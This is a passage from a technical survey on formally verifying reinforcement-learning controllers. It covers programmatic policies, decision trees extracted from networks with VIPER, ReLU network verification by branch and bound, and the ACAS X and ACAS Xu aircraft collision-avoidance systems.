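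In the most influential result, the program finished on all four tracks that neither policy had seen in training, while the network crashed on every one. Many later papers cite results of this kind as evidence that programs generalise better. But a test on four tracks gives little evidence of how the program would do on a fifth, and it does not show that the sketch was the reason the car stayed on the road.

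### What the two proofs cover

Verma and colleagues also used automatic tools to prove two kinds of property of the programs, which they could not do for the network in a reasonable time. The first is smoothness. If the engine-speed readings have changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For a steering program, the limit is 0.11 under the same condition on the track-position readings.

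The acceleration limit is easy to check by hand for this program, but nobody could do the same calculation for a network with three layers of 600 neurons. A total change of 0.006 shifts the output by at most about 0.32 through P (weight 3.97) and D (weight 48.79). If the car also crosses the 0.001 line, the target moves by 0.04, which shifts the output by another 0.16, for a total of about 0.48.

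The second property limits the size of the outputs. If the engine speed is between 0 and 1 and the track position is between −1 and 1, the steering output stays within ±101.08 and the acceleration output stays between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues admit that these bounds are of little use in TORCS, because the simulator clips the outputs to a much narrower range. Nearly all of the 101.08 comes from the D term when the car jumps from one edge of the track to the other between two readings. No real car moves like that, but the proof could not rule this out because it included no description of how cars move.

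For the same reason, neither property shows that the car stays on the track. Both describe the program's outputs for given inputs, while staying on the track is a closed-loop property. The second proof assumes that the car is still on the track, with a track position between −1 and 1. A steering program that always outputs 0 satisfies both properties but leaves the track at the first bend. The sketch permits this program, because all three coefficients can be set to 0.

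A sketch can guarantee an outcome only if every program in it has that outcome. For the cart, one could write

if d < (v + 1)(v + 2)/2 then brake, else E

and leave E entirely to the search. The threshold is the distance at which even speeding up passes the test for staying in the invariant φ, so a cart that starts in φ never goes through the wall, whatever program the search puts in place of E. This is stricter than the lists of permitted actions in the partial program, since at v = 3 and d = 7 it forces the cart to brake when holding would have been safe. It also needs the environment model from which φ came. The TORCS sketch was written without any such model, as a guess about what good driving programs look like.

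### PROPEL: leaving the sketch and coming back

NDPS imitates one fixed network, so its program can end up much worse than the network if the network's style of driving does not fit the language. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, address this with PROPEL, which alternates between two steps. It starts from a program π and adds the output of a network f, scaled by a small number λ:

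h(s) = π(s) + λf(s).

The gradient step keeps π fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train f, improving the combined policy h. Because h is now partly a network, it is outside the class of programs. The projection step then searches for a program that imitates h as closely as possible, and that program becomes the new π for the next round. Over many rounds, the program can improve in ways that small edits to its text would not have revealed, while the network stays close to what a program can express.

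PROPEL comes with a theorem about reward. Verma and colleagues work with cost, the negative of reward, and bound how far the average cost of the programs over T rounds exceeds that of the best program in the class. The excess is at most of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias and ε the error of the imitation step. Errors in individual rounds therefore do not pile up. The theorem assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, roughly a bowl with no separate valleys to get stuck in, and reinforcement-learning problems do not satisfy this in general. Even where it applies, the theorem says nothing about any rule that the reward leaves out.

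The experiments used 25 training runs on each of five tracks. PROPEL started from a simple hand-written PID controller that was slow but never crashed on any track. Training cut its lap time from 340 seconds to 125 on Ruudskogen and from 403 to 257 on Alpine-2. But 16 percent of the trained programs crashed on each of these two tracks, and 4 to 12 percent crashed on the other three. So a search that started from a safe program and stayed within the same class of programs sometimes ended with an unsafe one. NDPS programs crashed more often, 68 percent of them on Ruudskogen and 92 percent on Alpine-2.

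For one PROPEL program, the solver Z3 proved a smoothness limit, again a limit on outputs, in half a second. The sketch's guarantees also may not hold during training, because the mixed policy h drives the car in the gradient step and may not have the form that the sketch requires. Anderson and colleagues later adapted the scheme in a system called REVEL to keep every policy safe during training as well.

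### Marvel: a proof as the training signal

None of this accounts for the environment. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022) introduced Marvel, a framework that verifies the program and its environment together and uses the result to improve the program. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes in full what appears to be the same method, under the name VEL.

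VEL begins with a program trained for reward in the usual way, using an algorithm from Qiu and Zhu's *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* that needs no network to imitate. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* criticizes earlier methods for enumerating program structures greedily under the guidance of a pretrained network. Its algorithm instead makes the whole program differentiable, so that training can adjust structure and numbers together. An "if" then becomes a weighted mixture of its two branches, and the weight shifts smoothly from one to the other as the condition changes. Because the controller mixes both branches near the boundary, a reader who takes the "if" literally will get some actions slightly wrong, but the proof covers the mixture as it runs.

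The environment model is a set of differential equations. A tool called Flow* uses them to compute, for each time interval, a region containing every state the system could reach in it. The regions cover the moments between control decisions, which ordinary training never samples. They are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can grow with time. VEL's loss is the largest amount by which any point in these regions breaks the rule. For example, if the final position must be at most 0.05 and the last region extends to 0.08, the loss is 0.03. A loss of zero proves that the rule holds for all the starting states, because the regions contain every reachable state.

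If the loss is above zero, VEL nudges the program's numbers in random directions, runs the verifier on each variant, and estimates which change would lower the loss. It repeats this until the loss reaches zero. In one benchmark, an oscillating system must reach a small target within six seconds without touching an obstacle. The initial program passed extensive simulation tests, but the verifier could not confirm that it always reached the target, because the computed regions kept growing. VEL found a provable program in 26 seconds. It may have repaired a real fault or only chosen numbers that the verifier handles better, but either is enough to get a proof.

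Wang and Zhu obtained verified programs on all 14 of their benchmarks, and half of the programs needed no adjustment. Checking the final program took less than ten seconds on 12 of the benchmarks. On four benchmarks, neither of two neural network verification tools could prove the property for a network trained on the same task.

This is a much stronger result than the TORCS proofs, since it concerns where the system goes. Like a proof about a trained network, it no longer applies after retraining, and it depends on the equations being right. The starting sets are often tiny, such as a square 0.02 on a side for the oscillator, and most of the proofs cover a fixed period. Three also show that the system returns to a given region and stays safe in the meantime. For the pendulum, this region contains all the starting states, so the argument can be repeated forever. Wang and Zhu's *Deductive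 Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* extends this idea to sequences of subtasks with a separate policy for each. VEL itself is not guaranteed to succeed, because the loss can settle above zero, which leaves the designer with a program but no proof.

### Programs with loops, and programs by language models

Gradient methods suit programs made of formulas and smooth conditions. Once a language has loops, a tiny edit can change everything the program does, so researchers have to search over the program text. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, did this for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. Two earlier systems, LEAPS and HPRL, had trained a network to turn programs into points in a continuous space, which was meant to make the search easier. Carvalho and colleagues matched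 or beat both systems on all the tasks without a network. They used plain hill climbing, which randomly changes part of a program, moves to a variant that earns more reward, and stops when it finds none. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures*, report that programs with loops and branches, found from reward, outperform standard reinforcement learning on driving, walking and handling objects.

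Dropping the network removes one source of error but does not change the guarantee. Karel's grammar ensures that the robot uses only its five actions, but it also permits "while there is no marker here, turn left", which makes the robot spin forever in an empty cell.

Language models can now write the programs as well. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* uses FunSearch, a system that repeatedly has a language model propose new versions of a program and keeps the best-scoring ones. The programs had to find a way through mazes with wide corridors, where following a wall does not work. After 21 rounds, Qwen 2.5-Coder, an older open model, had produced a breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all cells in order of distance. It solved all ten test mazes at the training size of 20 by 20 cells and all ten at 100 by 100. Networks trained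 on the same task scored about 0.1 out of 1 at both sizes. The comparison is uneven because the language model's prompt explained how to read the whole map and the goal's position, while the task as posed is for an agent that senses only the cells next to it.

By 2026, language models could also write policies directly as network weights, as in Goworek and colleagues' Breakout experiment. Having a language model write the policy does not limit what the policy may do. A model that writes ordinary Python can produce anything Python can express, so the designer loses even the weak guarantee of a sketch. The designer can restore that guarantee by rejecting every program outside a chosen grammar, but a rule about outcomes still needs a proof for the program that remains. Reading the program can still reveal errors. The printed maze program, for example, fails to mark its starting cell as visited,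 which does no harm here but which a test based on reward would never have found.

### Do programs generalise better than networks?

A designer might be content with a sketch and no proof if programs stayed safe in new situations. The 2018 races seemed to support this, since the programs survived unseen tracks. But *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) hypothesizes that they survived because they drove slowly, and that a slow network would have survived too.

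To test this, the researchers changed one number in the network's reward. The original reward adds the car's speed along the track and subtracts terms for sideways movement and distance from the centre line, and they halved the weight on speed. The table compares the results on the four unseen tracks and shows in brackets the share of the cautious networks that finished.

| Unseen track | Program found by NDPS | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
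|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

These percentages exclude the many networks that failed in training. Only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to finish the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the two figures of 100 percent come from just four networks. They still show that some networks can transfer to these tracks.

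The results for Karel were similar. Earlier networks had failed when the grid grew from about 10 cells across to 100. The researchers gave a simple network the same narrow view as the programs, plus its own last action, and it scored perfectly on four of five tasks at the larger size. On the fifth, in which the robot must collect markers all over the grid, the network scored 0.04 and the programs scored 0.00. In a third test, a car had to leave a parking space tighter than any it had trained on. Two of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions and none of 15 networks did, but the average success rate was 16 percent for the programs and 18 percent for the networks.

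Programs still did clearly better than networks under equal rewards in the PROPEL experiments. Verma and colleagues trained on each of the five tracks and tested on the other four, which gives 20 combinations. At least half of the programs finished in 10 combinations, while at least half of the networks finished in only 2. In the other 10 combinations, most of the programs failed to finish. No program class in these tests was reliable enough to replace a proof.

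The 2025 paper conjectures that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage on new tracks if they became better at finding high-reward programs on the training tracks. The driving sketch contains fast, reckless programs, and on this view the 2018 and 2019 searches were too weak to find them. Nobody has tested the conjecture. If it is right, a stronger search over the same sketch would produce faster cars that crash more often without breaking any of the sketch's rules.

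## Does a proof about an extracted program cover the network it was copied from?

Verma and colleagues used a network to guide their search and then discarded it. A designer who needs the network's higher reward might instead copy the network into a small program, verify the program and deploy the network. The proof then covers the network only if the program and the network choose the same action, or nearly the same, in every state on which the proof relies, and copying by imitation does not establish that they do.

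### VIPER: copying a network into a decision tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that copies a network into a decision tree. Each inner node compares one input with a fixed number, such as "is d less than 7?", and each leaf names an action. The tree therefore divides the state space into boxes with one action in each, which makes it much easier to verify than a network.

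VIPER needs the trained network and an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. V(s) is the value of state s if the network makes all the choices. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. The first round runs the network, and later rounds run the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
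3. Draw a new sample from all the data, in which the chance of picking state s is proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions.
4. Fit a decision tree to this sample with a standard algorithm.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is the reward lost if the worst action replaces the network's choice. For a cart with a large crash penalty, the weight is high at d = 6 and v = 4, where every action except braking leads to a crash. It is low at d = 60 and v = 1, where a mistake wastes only a little time. A small tree therefore uses its nodes for states where errors lose the most reward. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967.

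Bastani and colleagues prove, for a related algorithm, that the copy's expected reward over an episode of T steps falls short of the network's by at most about T times the average weighted training loss. The theorem requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER uses the weights only as a heuristic. Like PROPEL's theorem, the bound concerns only reward, and a copy can score almost as well as the network but still crash from a rare starting state.

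### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Their most complete proof concerns a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from hitting the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The state consists of five real numbers, and the proof assumes that the ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2. The researchers only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies again from each return. They wrote the game's physics and the tree as logical constraints over 40 steps and used the solver Z3 to search for a run in which the ball fails to return.

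Z3 found that the 31-node tree, which had played perfectly in testing, could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs: adding a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the region where the tree went wrong, or lengthening the paddle by one unit. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than the policy, so a designer can make that kind of repair only if the physical system can be changed. The ability to add a node by hand makes programs attractive, since nobody knows how to insert such an exception into a network's weights by hand.

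Bastani and colleagues also tested the original network in the situation where the extracted tree had failed. The network did not lose, but they note that they cannot know whether it loses in other situations. After the repair, the tree had a proof of safety, but the network still had none.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no environment model for Atari Pong, so it could not prove anything about winning or losing. It instead measured robustness, meaning how much all the inputs can change without changing the chosen action, at five random states. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. This was a different network from the one VIPER had copied. The copied network chose its actions from screen images, while the tree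 used a handful of numbers extracted from those images.

The last system was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright on top of it. A tree with a single test and two leaves kept the pole up for all 200 steps in trials. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays within a set angle, but only for the first ten steps, and only with a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the reward had only required the pole not to fall. To get a tree they could prove stable, they had to copy a different teacher, a controller computed from the physical model. That proof covers starts within 0.03 of the goal in each coordinate, and it also uses approximate physics.

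### Longer proofs about trees

A tree verified for 10 steps can still fail later. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained new cart-pole trees by VIPER's method and by SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, without a network. They then chose three high-scoring trees of each kind. All six passed verification for 10 steps, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200, and for one tree it got no further than step 27. The researchers also found runs in which two of the VIPER trees break the rule. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the fault.

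Like VEL's verifier, König and colleagues' verifier computes sets that are slightly larger than the true sets of reachable states, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. It starts with a box that contains all starting states, splits the box wherever a test in the tree divides it, moves each piece forward under the one action the tree assigns to it, and repeats. When a piece breaks the rule, König and colleagues trace it back several steps, use the region it came from as a starting point for more training, and verify the new tree.

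In 53 of 60 runs on mountain-car, where a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley, this produced a tree with a proof that covered every starting position for the full 200 steps. Extra training without the traced-back regions succeeded in 46 runs, so most of the gain came from repeated training and checking. On cart-pole, the average number of proved steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. No cart-pole run produced a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

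All these checks cover only the moments when the policy acts, so they would miss a quadrotor that briefly leaves its safety corridor in between. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gave the first method for tree policies that also covers the time between decisions. Schilling and colleagues applied it to a 177-node tree that imitates a network flying a quadrotor, and proved that the quadrotor reaches its goal without leaving the corridor. For a five-node cart-pole tree, the proof has no time limit, because after some number of steps the computed sets contained no new states. They also show that no algorithm can decide whether a tree is safe over unlimited time for all trees, even with extremely simple physics, and they failed to verify a cart-pole task that starts with the pole hanging down.

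In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) verify policies that combine many trees instead of using just one. They group together states that satisfy the same conditions from a list, then reason about the groups.

### One state of disagreement

All of these proofs are about trees. Schilling and colleagues state that imitation doesn't guarantee correctness, and in the cart example even a small disagreement between the network and the program can make the network unsafe. Suppose someone has copied a network into the earlier cart program, "brake if d is less than 3v, otherwise hold the speed", which is safe whenever the cart starts with a speed of at most 4 and a distance of at least 6. The program brakes at d = 6 and v = 4.

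Suppose the network chooses the same action as the program in every state except this one, where it keeps the cart's speed unchanged. The cart moves to d = 2 with v = 4. Braking then takes it to d = −1 with v = 3, and the other two actions are worse. With d up to 100 and v up to 10, the two policies agree in 1,110 of 1,111 states, or 99.9 percent. Of the 475 permitted starts with d up to 100, only this one leads to a crash, so 100 test runs from random starts have about an 81 percent chance of missing it.

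A higher rate of agreement would not make the proof cover the network, because the rate is an average over sampled states, while safety is a claim about all states. With real-valued distances, the region of disagreement could be too small for any feasible number of samples to hit. VIPER also samples the wrong states for this purpose. After the first round, it takes them from the tree's own runs, which makes sense if the tree will be deployed. But a deployed network visits the states its own actions lead to, and a single different action can take it to states the tree never visited.

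### When the proof carries over

There is a condition under which a proof about the program does cover the network. Let P be the program, N the network and f the environment model, so that f(s, a) is the state that follows s under action a. Let φ be an inductive invariant for the program, and suppose that actions are numbers, such as a braking force. For some tolerance ε, two things must hold:

- Closeness: in every state s in φ, the network's action differs from the program's by at most ε, so |N(s) − P(s)| ≤ ε.
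- Robustness: from every state s in φ, the system stays in φ even if the program's action is off by up to ε. That is, f(s, P(s) + e) is in φ for every error e with |e| ≤ ε.

We still have to show that the network cannot leave φ in one step. For any state s in φ, let e = N(s) − P(s). By closeness, |e| ≤ ε. The network's action is P(s) + e, so by robustness the next state is also in φ. Therefore φ is an inductive invariant for the network as well.

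An ordinary invariant often fails the robustness requirement. For example, the invariant for Feng and colleagues' train is x + v²/2 ≤ p, where x is the train's position, v is its speed and p is the point it must not pass. This leaves exactly the distance needed to stop when braking at 1 metre per second squared. From 20 metres per second, that distance is 200 metres, but a network that brakes at 0.95 needs about 211 and overshoots. To tolerate errors of up to 0.1, the designer can use x + v²/1.8 ≤ p. Under any braking rate b of at least 0.9, the left-hand side changes at the rate v − vb/0.9, which is never positive, so the train stays in the invariant. At 20 metres per second, the program must then start braking about 222 metres before p instead of 200.

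The cart has only three actions, so the network either chooses the same action as the program or a different one, with no small errors in between. At d = 6 and v = 4, only braking keeps the cart in φ, so the network must match the program. At d = 7 and v = 3, braking and holding are both safe, so the network can choose either one, even if the program chooses the other. For policies with discrete actions like these, it is better to check directly that the network's action keeps the system in φ from every state in φ. The program is then needed only to find the invariant.

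In either form, the condition includes a claim about the network in every state of φ, which a proof about the program cannot establish. A designer who copied the network to avoid proving things about it must therefore still prove this claim. The task is easier than before, because closeness concerns only single outputs of the network and the invariant covers behavior over time. Marzari and colleagues describe tools for such step-wise claims as the most mature ones for learned policies.

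### Establishing the bound

Control engineers have worked on this condition from the opposite direction, training a network to copy a trusted controller that is too slow. The usual example is model predictive control, which at every step plans several steps ahead and applies the first action of the plan. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) designed such a controller for a chemical reactor to tolerate errors of up to 0.0051 in its action, which ranges from 0 to 2. They trained a network on 1.6 million of the controller's decisions. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 710 milliseconds for the controller.

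They checked closeness by sampling. The network stayed within the tolerance throughout 99.87 percent of 34,980 simulated runs, from which they concluded, with 99 percent confidence, that it is safe for at least 99 percent of random starts. It exceeded the tolerance in the other 45 or so runs. Those runs did not necessarily fail, because closeness is sufficient but not necessary for safety, but they show that the network did not stay within the tolerance on the whole invariant. The procedure took about 500 hours of computing.

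Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistics with a bound that covers the gaps between samples. It needs two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change as the state changes. Let these be L_P for the controller and L_N for the network, and let the network be within ε₀ of the controller at every training state. At a distance r from the nearest training state, the controller's action has changed by at most L_P·r and the network's by at most L_N·r. The two therefore differ by at most

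(L_P + L_N)·r + ε₀.

With L_P = 2, L_N = 3, ε₀ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.06, every state must be within 0.01 of a training state. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, covering a unit square takes 2,500 training states, and covering a four-dimensional unit cube takes 6.25 million.

The argument also fails wherever the controller's action jumps, as a decision tree's does at every threshold. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore require a training state in the same smooth region as the state in question, and they acknowledge that a dense grid does not ensure this. The constants must also be true upper bounds, but finite differences, one of the methods they suggest for the controller's constant, gives only an estimate because it compares nearby samples.

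For some networks, a solver can compute the largest disagreement exactly. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) does this over a whole region of states and proves that stability carries over if the largest disagreement is small enough. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) derives a threshold for linear systems. If the largest disagreement is below that threshold, the system controlled by the network stays in an invariant set and satisfies its constraints.

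The copy can also be exact. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network into a tree that chooses the same action for every input. The tolerance is therefore zero, and a proof about the tree's actions also holds for the network. The networks use a common kind of neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged. Once it is known which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula. The tree tests the neurons one after another to determine this, then finds the action with the highest score.

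Chang and colleagues verify the tree but run the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain-car, but at most twice as fast for cart-pole, which has four inputs instead of two. The networks were small, with at most a few dozen neurons per layer. When they gave the solver a whole cart-pole run as a single problem, it did not finish within 60,000 seconds for any run longer than ten steps, for either the tree or the network. Their trees test weighted sums of all the inputs, so they are harder to read than VIPER's.

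### Which policy to deploy

The simplest remedy is to deploy the program and discard the network, so that the proof covers exactly what runs. For this reason, *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to several agents acting together, judges its trees by how well the trees themselves perform. The program usually earns less reward than the network. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189. The tree also had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

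If the program will run without the network, copying the network may not be the best way to find it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows that small trees trained by imitation waste nodes on states they never reach. The paper's method instead searches for the tree of a given size with the highest reward, and trees with seven tests came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 environments. The method needs a complete model of the environment with a finite list of states, and a safety rule still requires its own proof.

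Proving the bound does not reduce the network's speed or reward, but like any proof about a trained network, it no longer applies after retraining. This method suits a small network that will not change and was copied from a controller built to tolerate errors.

The remaining choice is to run the network and keep the program as a fallback. Zhu and colleagues do this because their program only approximates the network. If the network proposes holding the speed at d = 6 and v = 4, a monitor computes that this would take the state outside φ, and the program brakes instead. The monitor needs the environment model at run time, but the designer can retrain the network without a new proof because the existing proof holds for any action the network proposes.

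## Can a trained network itself be proved to obey the rule?

A designer who wants to run a network without a monitor or a copied program has to prove that the network itself obeys the rule. Such a proof covers one fixed set of weights.

### Turning a rule into a search

Most tools for such proofs handle networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron forms a weighted sum z of its inputs, adds a constant and outputs max(0, z). Take a version of the cart in which the network reads only the distance d and outputs an acceleration y, with negative values for braking. It has three hidden neurons:

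z₁ = d − 4, z₂ = d − 6, z₃ = d − 10

h₁ = max(0, z₁), h₂ = max(0, z₂), h₃ = max(0, z₃)

y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 3

The rule is "never speed up when d is below 10". A verifier searches for a distance d that violates it, meaning one that satisfies these equations with 0 ≤ d ≤ 10 and y > 0. If none exists, the rule holds at every distance in the range.

Every constraint except the three max equations is linear, and standard algorithms solve large sets of linear constraints quickly. A ReLU becomes linear once the sign of its input is known. If z ≥ 0, the neuron is active and h = z. If z ≤ 0, it is inactive and h = 0. Three neurons give 2³ = 8 combinations, each an easy linear problem. With 300 neurons there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

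### Bounds and case splits

Bound propagation passes ranges rather than single numbers through the network. With d between 0 and 10, z₃ is never positive, so h₃ is always 0 and can be ignored. h₁ ranges from 0 to 6 and h₂ from 0 to 4. These ranges allow y to be as large as 6 − 0 − 3 = 3, which does not exclude a violation. The bound is too loose because it combines h₁ = 6, which occurs only at d = 10, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when d is at most 6.

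A better method keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same d. It encloses each undecided neuron between straight lines. Over this range h₁ is at most 0.6d, and h₂ is at least a(d − 6) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Hence

y ≤ 0.6d − a(d − 6) − 3.

With a = 0.6, the terms in d cancel and the bound is 0.6. That is much closer to the true value than 3, but still above zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

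What remains is to split the problem into cases, on the sign of z₂:

- If d ≤ 6, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so y is at most −1.
- If d ≥ 6, both neurons are active and h₁ − h₂ = (d − 4) − (d − 6) = 2, so y is exactly −1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the network obeys the rule, and the proof needed two cases instead of eight. This mix of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting wherever the bound is inconclusive, until it has ruled out a violation in every branch or found one.

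Suppose further training changes the constant −3 to −1.5. Then y is 0.5 in the second case, and the verifier returns a distance at which the cart speeds up, such as d = 7. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues show in *Reluplex* (2017) that this search problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can easily check a proposed violation by running the network. It is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

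To turn a 3-SAT problem into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all n clauses. An input that makes the sum equal to n solves the 3-SAT problem.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the construction needs extra neurons that force each input to be 0 or 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step does not work, because it also allows 0.5. An easy fix is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal 0. This expression equals x up to one half and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

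A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm can do that. This concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: the table

The best-documented attempts to verify a real policy concern aircraft, and they began with a policy stored as a table rather than a network. ACAS X is a US Federal Aviation Administration system that warns pilots of possible collisions and advises them to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process. As with a learned policy, they discouraged collisions only through the reward, which included a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. They then computed the best policy by dynamic programming, which produced a huge table of scores.

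In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, independently of the table, when each advisory is safe. A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", they took the slowest response that the system's specification permits, in which the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then holds it. Every other permitted flight path lies above this one. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path or more than 500 feet away horizontally.

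They then proved that if every advisory meets its own condition when the system issues it, no near collision ever happens, however often the advice changes. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations, and people had to guide the proof assistant, KeYmaera X. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort at hundreds of hours and offers a method that automatically derives an explicit description of such safe regions. The explicit form matters because a computer can test it quickly on a given state, while the form that was easiest to prove refers to all future times. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem as an example of how to carry a proof from one form to the other.

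With the explicit conditions, Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648 billion states for which the table stores scores. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition and some other advisory met it. Among the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, about 15 billion were counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice and strengthen it later. When they allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how quickly and how sharply they assumed pilots react.

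In one of the states they found, the aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500. If neither changes its vertical speed, the aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the two will pass roughly 30 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

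A counterexample does not always mean danger, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The check covers only the stored points, not the interpolated advice between them, and it assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: the networks

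A version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers trained 45 networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs (scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side).

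These networks were the test case for Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear constraints. Reluplex starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that neuron's equation five times. In the experiments, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

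Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, they proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever outputs "clear of conflict". Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower (the network chooses the option with the lowest score). They proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total, and ran out of time on the other four.

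Some properties failed. In 35 of 36 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advice even when the intruder was far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the rule. Reluplex also found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, a real error that the developers planned to fix by retraining.

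All ten are input-output properties. A network that never reports clear of conflict when an intruder is straight ahead may still advise a turn that fails to avoid the intruder. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most research on these networks had checked only such properties, although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. They analysed the closed loop by rounding the states to a grid and working backwards from collisions. They refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks, which had passed most of the published checks, also let aircraft collide.

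### A condition on the network that covers all time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) found a way to get a closed-loop guarantee from an input-output check, which they describe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. For the cart, the invariant φ and the test for staying in it combine into one condition on the network:

in every state with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, the new speed v′ that the network chooses satisfies d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2.

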